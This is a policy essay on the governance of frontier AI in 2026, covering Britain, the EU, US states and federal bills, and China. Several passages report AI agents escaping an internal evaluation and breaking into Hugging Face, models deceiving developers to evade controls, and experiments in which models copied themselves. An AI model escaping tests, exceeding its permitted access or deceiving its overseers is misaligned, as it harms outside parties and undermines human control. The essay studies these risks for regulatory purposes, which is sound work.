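AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of AISI research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations.

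Some of the companies' figures had risen quickly. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of the research, though Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. In September, at OpenAI's customer prices, those agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

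These figures are good evidence that the companies use AI heavily, but weaker evidence that AI is doing the most important parts of research well, because an agent can spend six working days on experiments that turn out to be useless. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes some of AISI's own measurements. The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete autonomously had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five. These results do not depend on the companies' accounts, but hacking is only one of the skills an AI researcher would need.

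The letter's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its own more capable successor. Progress that once took years might then take much less time. De Zoete and Burnikell thought AI's role in building AI could speed up development considerably as early as 2027.

However, they thought people might still be in danger even if AI did only part of the research. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems. Any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This argument is easier to accept than many accounts of how people might lose control, because it does not assume that an AI wants to escape or that no human researchers remain.

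De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This doesn't show that the techniques will fail, but a government that waited for proof of failure might get it only once such a system was already running.

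Outsiders may also learn of new abilities late. According to Inc. Russia, the directors are concerned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them.

The directors wrote in their conclusion that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They did not know when development would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, might slow development. They acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' internal assessments.

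Press reports differ on whether the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" came from the letter or from Burnham. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributes it to the letter, while Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) attributes it to Burnham. Both may be right, because Burnham was reading parts of the letter aloud.

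### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Burnham read those passages on 30 November at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of parliamentary committees question the prime minister. He told the committee that the world was at a "tipping point" where AI could start to cause significant harm, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also called AI a potential "major force for good" and said he did not want to be alarmist. AISI published the letter the same day, at his request.

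He connected the warning to a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. He said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. The attack is evidence that AI can help people do harm, but it has little bearing on whether AI will soon build its own successors.

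Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, its purpose is to make use of AI's opportunities while managing it safely. With the prime minister as chair, departments will find it harder to leave the subject to Narayan. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and he asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027, partly so that independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

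A few days later, in early December, Times Radio asked Narayan, a minister who attends Cabinet, whether he agreed with an AI expert who had said that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He was responding to someone else's words in a radio interview and put no probability on extinction, so his answer is better evidence of his own concern than of government policy.

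### Warnings without law

One objection to the British approach is that a warning does not oblige anyone to act. AISI has no statutory powers over developers. Inc. Russia reported that the standards AISI planned to propose after the letter would be voluntary and would cover monitoring models, transparency in automated research and managing risk.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements. She also asked what rules existed for reporting such incidents. Later that month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

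Ritchie argues that the case for Labour's promise has become stronger since 2024. It then depended heavily on what models might do one day, but Mythos has since found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Some developers also say they want governments to act. LBC reported that in October 2026 OpenAI told a Commons committee that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and Anthropic said that industry alone should not govern the technology. Companies that say this may still oppose a particular bill, but their statements make it harder for ministers to argue that any regulation at all would end the companies' cooperation.

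The government does plan to legislate on cyber security. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set tougher rules for providers of essential services such as health, energy and water, and would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall mainly on potential victims. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report it quickly, while Burnham is still only asking AI developers to report incidents quickly.

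Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to its results. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and said of the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone". A British law could not easily stop a company from training a dangerous model in California, and it might lock in requirements that soon became outdated.

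But companies can refuse to cooperate even when Britain does not regulate them. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The White House also temporarily barred British access to the latest American models, and lifted the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. Voluntary testing therefore depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the American government.

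Stuart Harvey, who runs the technology company Datactic, suggested in ITPro that Britain consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. This would give the government leverage, because companies want British customers. It would work less well for a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories abroad, one of the situations that worried AISI's directors.

Some politicians want international law, either instead of a British act or alongside one. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, has called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. The Liberal Democrats want an immediate pause on developing it while countries negotiate a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Both proposals answer the objection that Britain cannot act alone, but they need the agreement of the United States and China, as does Burnham's compact. Burnham acknowledged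 that the world could not wait until the G20 leaders meet in November 2027.

MPs have also had trouble questioning AISI itself. In a letter published by UK Parliament in September 2026, a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away. To decide whether voluntary testing is enough, Parliament needs to hear from AISI as well as from ministers.

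### Investment and safety

British ministers want AI companies to invest in the country, while officials look for dangers in those companies' products. Kyle (2025) said in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025* that countries using AI in their national interest would be the "economic superpowers of the future", and that Britain must "think like the US". Critics suspect that a government competing for investment will keep finding reasons to delay rules that investors might dislike.

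The official reply, which Kyle gave to Onwurah, is that Britain cannot seize the opportunity of AI unless it mitigates the risks. This is partly right, since hospitals and banks will be slow to adopt systems they do not trust. Delay also harms businesses. City AM described uncertainty about regulation as one of the biggest drags on growth. But safety and growth will sometimes conflict, for example if AISI finds a serious fault in a model just as its developer is choosing where to build a data centre. The promised bill would have shown how ministers meant to handle such conflicts.

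The conflict also involves individuals who move between government and industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. Such appointments do not prove that anyone has acted improperly, but they matter more in Britain than they would under fixed legal duties, because so much depends on informal cooperation between officials and companies.

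Narayan reconciled the two aims in an answer on Times Radio. Just after saying he was worried about extinction, he described a "chronic risk" that Britain would again depend on foreign technology companies. He argued that in the long term Britain could reduce the dangers of AI only by building the technology at home, "shaped by our values". A strong domestic industry would give Britain more influence over how companies develop AI and make AISI less dependent on permission from abroad. But it would also add another competitor to the race, and ministers who had promoted a British developer would have their own reasons to hope its models passed the tests.

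## The European Union and US states: catastrophic risk written into law

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the most capable AI models look for large-scale dangers and tell the authorities about them. Britain has no such law, so Anthropic was free to withhold a model from AISI, as it reportedly did in September 2026.

The main reason for using law is competition. Suppose a company has promised to test every model for two months before release. If a rival releases a better model, the company's managers may honestly conclude that keeping the promise would only give customers to someone less careful. A law makes the rival test as well. OpenAI, which such a law would bind, accepted part of this argument in a June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, writing that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". *Democratic Governance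 of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprinted the blueprint with a detailed critique.

Supporters also argue that the duties cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. California's law concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If a duty to assess and disclose risks lowered the chance of a $1 billion incident by one percentage point, it would save $10 million in expected damage, in addition to any lives saved. The company would pay for the assessment, while people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

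This calculation assumes that the duties lower the chance of disaster, which critics doubt. Legislators also have to define in advance which models and harms the law covers, and the EU and the states have done so differently.

### How the EU's AI Act works

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

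Officials cannot tell from this definition alone which models to regulate, so Article 51 sets a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because very many people use it.

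Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that run it against attack and theft.

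The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show this by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

Signatories to the Code must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four, along with threats to fundamental rights. A company that has signed the Code therefore has to assess loss of control even if it considers the risk far-fetched. It must also set its own limit for each risk beforehand, and go ahead with a model only if the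 risk stays within that limit.

The Code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own testers, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if it can show that the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model already assessed. It may also proceed without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Both exceptions are reasonable, since few people are qualified to do this work and repeating an assessment of a nearly identical model would waste their time. However, the developer makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies, and a developer in a hurry could interpret either one too broadly.

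The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to fix problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Stan (2026) reported that it can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

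A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal "qualified alert". The Commission can then investigate or evaluate the model, but it does not have to act. The panel is still in a stronger position than Britain's AISI in one important way, because it warns a body that can take a model off the market.

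### The first enforcement steps

The Commission planned to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers where discussions were not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Those whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

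Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, convened the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss that summer's break-ins by AI agents. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. A government without legal powers would have had to rely on those documents or request more voluntary disclosure.

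It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was taking part in an internal evaluation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute the Act's reach. A Commission official answered that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market.

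The official's reading makes practical sense, because an agent attacking a company's servers is no longer confined to a test. A court might still hold that losing control of a model is different from putting it on the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

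The same people said in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December the Commission had not announced any breach of the Act or fined either company.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to pursue such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

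### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried to regulate catastrophic risk with SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

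Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did OpenAI. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He thought this could create a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

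A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which applies the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposes different duties. It mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. It has no outside audit, shutdown requirement or general duty of reasonable care.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in numbers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

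- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These numbers give companies and courts a definite threshold to apply, but it is far below existential risk. A company has the same duty to write a plan and follow it whether an accident might kill 60 people or everyone, although a careful company would presumably plan for the two very differently.

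Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heavier duties. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they must publish a framework covering their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, how they protect model weights, and how they decide on internal use and release. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. These developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

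The state laws count most kinds of events as incidents only if they cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also count cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An agent that escaped from a test and read another company's files, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, might therefore not count, even though regulators would want to hear about it before a worse escape.

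### New York, Illinois and the assessors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same outline but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 with the same 72-hour limit. Both states can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation, compared with California's $1 million per violation. Both also require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

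A state that requires audits must decide who may carry them out, and two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with this. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to submit to assessment, but also a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a simpler measure, a public register of AI auditors with a way to report their misconduct. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how it might license private certifiers.

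Some Republicans also support these laws. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary with almost 70 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

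### The Great American AI Act

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, notably with the December 2025 order, but only Congress can pass a national law to replace them. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have taken most of its rules for frontier developers from the three states' laws and stopped the states from enforcing their own.

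The largest addition was a new kind of assessor, the independent verification organisation, which CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have licensed. Every large frontier developer would have had to hire one within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The verifier would have received unredacted documents and checked whether the company was obeying the law and, unlike an auditor under the White House Accord, whether its precautions were adequate. CAISI could also have ordered extra audits, for instance after an incident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator.

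In exchange, the draft barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). This is a good argument for a national law, since an engineered virus released in Texas would spread to other states, but a weaker one for removing state laws before the federal system can replace them. Khan warned of a gap in which state laws would be gone and federal methods for measuring loss of control would not yet exist.

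Few of the groups whose support the draft needed liked it. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption (federal law overriding state law) a "non-starter". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the "current floor" of state law into a "federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax.

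Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, licensed verifiers would now assess only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Companies in the tier below would need an annual compliance audit. But the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has claimed. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could challenge either in court.

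The new bill still blocked states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A September copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), summarising Politico, reports that she also wants disclosure and audits covering recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

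Another House bill shows how hard it is to write a definition that covers even an accident that has already happened. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. But it covers only incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The EU's exemption for testing creates much the same difficulty.

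### One developer under each law

The table shows the main duties of a hypothetical developer that has $600 million in annual revenue, trains a model with 2×10²⁶ operations, and releases it in Europe and the United States in 2028. The training compute is 20 times the EU threshold and twice the American one, and the company's revenue also makes it a large frontier developer in all three states. The table includes the two federal proposals as if Congress had passed them in their original form.

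| Law or proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators if the developer has signed the Code and no exception applies | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover ($18 million), whichever is higher |
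| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on the model; report incidents within 15 days | State officials; no outside audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, but report incidents within 72 hours; file ownership details | State officials; no outside audit | $3 million for a repeated violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties to New York's, plus an annual audit | An independent auditor and state officials | $3 million for a repeated violation |
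| Great American AI Act (draft) | Similar duties to California's; hire a licensed verifier | The verifier, every six months; CAISI can order more audits | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Publish a report on the model and report incidents; if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, also publish a framework and undergo an annual audit | An independent auditor, if it has spent that much; no licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

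None of the three states tests models before release. If a company publishes a weak framework and follows it, the state has little ground for complaint unless the framework omits something the law requires. The AI Office, by contrast, can examine the model itself and demand changes.

A fine of $3 million is 0.5 per cent of this company's revenue, while the EU maximum is 3 per cent. Commentators disagree about how the federal draft compares with the state laws. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the draft would vastly expand liability because each day counts as a new violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the state laws do not clearly limit fines to one violation a day, so a company that broke several rules at once might pay more under them. The answer depends on how courts count violations, which they have had almost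 no opportunity to do.

When the sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 billion between June and July 2026, the company would also have lost its licensed verifier, even though its model could be as dangerous as one from a company ten times its size.

### Thresholds, paperwork and departures

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 applies to all of these laws, because the number of training operations is only loosely related to danger. Better training methods let a later model match an earlier one with less computing, and a small model built for biology might help a weapon-maker more than a huge one built for conversation. Thresholds based on revenue leave a different gap, since a laboratory funded by investors that sells nothing could train an enormous model and still avoid the duties that the states place on large developers.

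The defence of compute thresholds is that they are practical, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before it begins but learns what a model can do only after building it. A threshold also only determines which models developers must examine, not which models are dangerous. This defence is fair as long as officials can correct the selection. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the American thresholds and not lower them. That would help exempt a harmless company but would not bring a dangerous small model under the rules.

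A more serious problem is that companies may produce paperwork without becoming safer. Khan pointed out that under OpenAI's blueprint, which resembles the state laws, the developer would write its own framework and decide what to remove from its published reports, and the auditor would test compliance with that framework. A company can also write many pages about a risk, such as loss of control, that has no agreed measure. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a duty to publish a framework evidently does not prevent such accidents.

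Publication can still help because employees can report a company that crosses its stated limits, and the laws in California and Illinois protect those who do. Regulators can also ask better questions when they know what a company claims to have done. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work failed. This might work, but developers would choose among the verifiers and may prefer a lenient verifier over a better one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently saw this danger, since the bill requires an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

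*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. His association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI. Schruers was mostly concerned about smaller businesses, but the state laws on catastrophic risk put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

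A company of that size would lose many customers by leaving California or the EU, and would avoid only some reports and an audit. OpenAI also seems able to accept the rules, since it asked Congress in its blueprint to adopt the core of the three state laws nationwide. A company is more likely to withdraw partly, by releasing its best model late in Europe or keeping it for internal use. California at least requires large developers to explain how they decide on internal use. The EU has less power over a model that never reaches its market, unless the courts accept the Commission's view of models that escape from tests.

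## China: loss of control as a matter for the state

Chinese leaders say publicly that people could lose control of AI, and they treat preventing this as the state's responsibility. However, China's most detailed binding rules mainly cover the content AI systems produce for the public.

The Chinese government argues that development and security depend on each other. On this view, a country that falls behind in AI will rely on foreign suppliers for technology it needs to defend itself. It must also be able to control its AI to keep benefiting from it. Companies pursue their own interests, the argument goes, so the state has to set limits and make sure someone can step in when a system goes wrong.

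In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control and for tests that match the level of risk. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that stop other countries from developing AI. This is partly a complaint about American limits on chip exports, but it is also a serious argument about safety. A country that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to follow them, and denying it chips does not make the models it still builds any safer.

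The American government draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had just restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Chinese officials think such measures use safety as a reason to shut China out.

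### What Chinese leaders have said

Wu Zhaohui, then vice-minister of science and technology, spoke for China at Bletchley Park in 2023. He said all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI, and he called for developers to share it as open source. He also offered to help build an international governance system with wide participation. China signed the declaration, which mentioned catastrophic harm, but Wu emphasized access to AI.

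Later statements were more direct about control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that can't safely accelerate unless its brakes work. That April, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The government had already added AI safety to its national emergency plan.

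Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October 2026 that China and the United States were both responsible for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) also quotes him calling for "globally applicable rules and standards". Xi repeated the point about human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

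These statements are hard to interpret because "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. It can mean that an operator is able to switch off a machine. Officials have also long used "secure and controllable" to describe technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and internet regulators want to control what people read. A speech calling for controllable AI may therefore have little to do with AI that resists its operators.

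### Documents that advise

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control among its guiding principles. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued it with guidance from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. One risk it describes is a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, seeks power and competes with people for control. This is close to what Western researchers mean by existential risk, although the Framework does not estimate how likely it is.

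The Framework also warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In this case, the information escapes, and the danger comes from the people who obtain it. A developer might prevent this by filtering a model's training data, but filtering would do little to stop a model from deceiving its operators.

The Framework calls for developers and users of AI to keep final decisions in human hands and to have a way to intervene in an emergency, such as a circuit breaker that halts the system. It proposes five grades of risk, based on what a system is used for, how capable it is and how widely it is used. This is more flexible than a threshold based on training compute, because a modest model running a power grid could receive a high grade. But the grades depend on judgement, and the Framework imposes no penalty on a company that grades its own model's risk too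 low.

China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025 and addressed it to other countries. Most of its 13 points concern matters such as infrastructure, data, open source and help for developing countries. In the part on safety, China asks governments to assess risks, develop ways of testing AI, and share information about threats. On the day of the release, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Neither the plan nor the Framework is legally binding.

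### Rules that bind

China's main binding rules on chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities before offering the service to the public in China. The Measures exempt research and products that the Chinese public cannot use. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without filing anything under these rules, much as it could under the EU's exemption for research.

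A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, explains what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It must answer nearly all of a third set, so that a company cannot pass by building a model that refuses everything.

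These tests are suited to censoring a chatbot. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude or politically awkward, but not if they explain how to make a pathogen. The questions also reveal little about what an AI agent does when it has access to other computers. The document tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, but it provides no test or pass mark for any of these.

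The standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its code, GB/T, indicates. But officials use it to judge filings, so a company that ignored it would struggle to get its service approved. This makes it stronger in practice than the Framework.

Two other binding texts come closer to addressing frontier risk. Ethics rules in force since December 2023 require outside expert review of research on highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at stake. This requirement could cover some dangerous AI agents, and it applies before a product reaches the public. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks. It gives officials a legal basis for further rules but does not itself require developers to test whether a model would evade control.

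### Who tests the models

Under the generative AI rules, the company can do the security assessment itself or pay another organisation to do it. Provincial and national internet regulators then review the filing and can test the service. The regulators are independent of the company and can keep a product off the market, a power that Britain's AISI lacks. But they are part of the government whose authority the content rules protect, and people outside the government cannot easily check their decisions.

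Researchers elsewhere in China do test for loss of control. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. In ten attempts each, Meta's model succeeded five times and Alibaba's nine times. The experiment did not test whether the models would try to copy themselves unprompted or could get past the defences of a well-run company.

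Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has tested a wider range of dangers. Its July 2025 report included cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory used a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk, and found no model over a red line. Most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models crossed it. The laboratory is independent of the companies whose models it examined, but not of the state, and it develops its own models.

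The China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself to foreign governments in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It can bring capable people into international discussions, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. Some members belong to the state and others build AI, so their independence varies.

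Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is closer to a third-party evaluator. In November 2025, it launched a platform that compares Chinese and foreign models on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on loss of control. It can test models that are already available, but no Chinese rule requires developers to give it access to unreleased models or act on its results.

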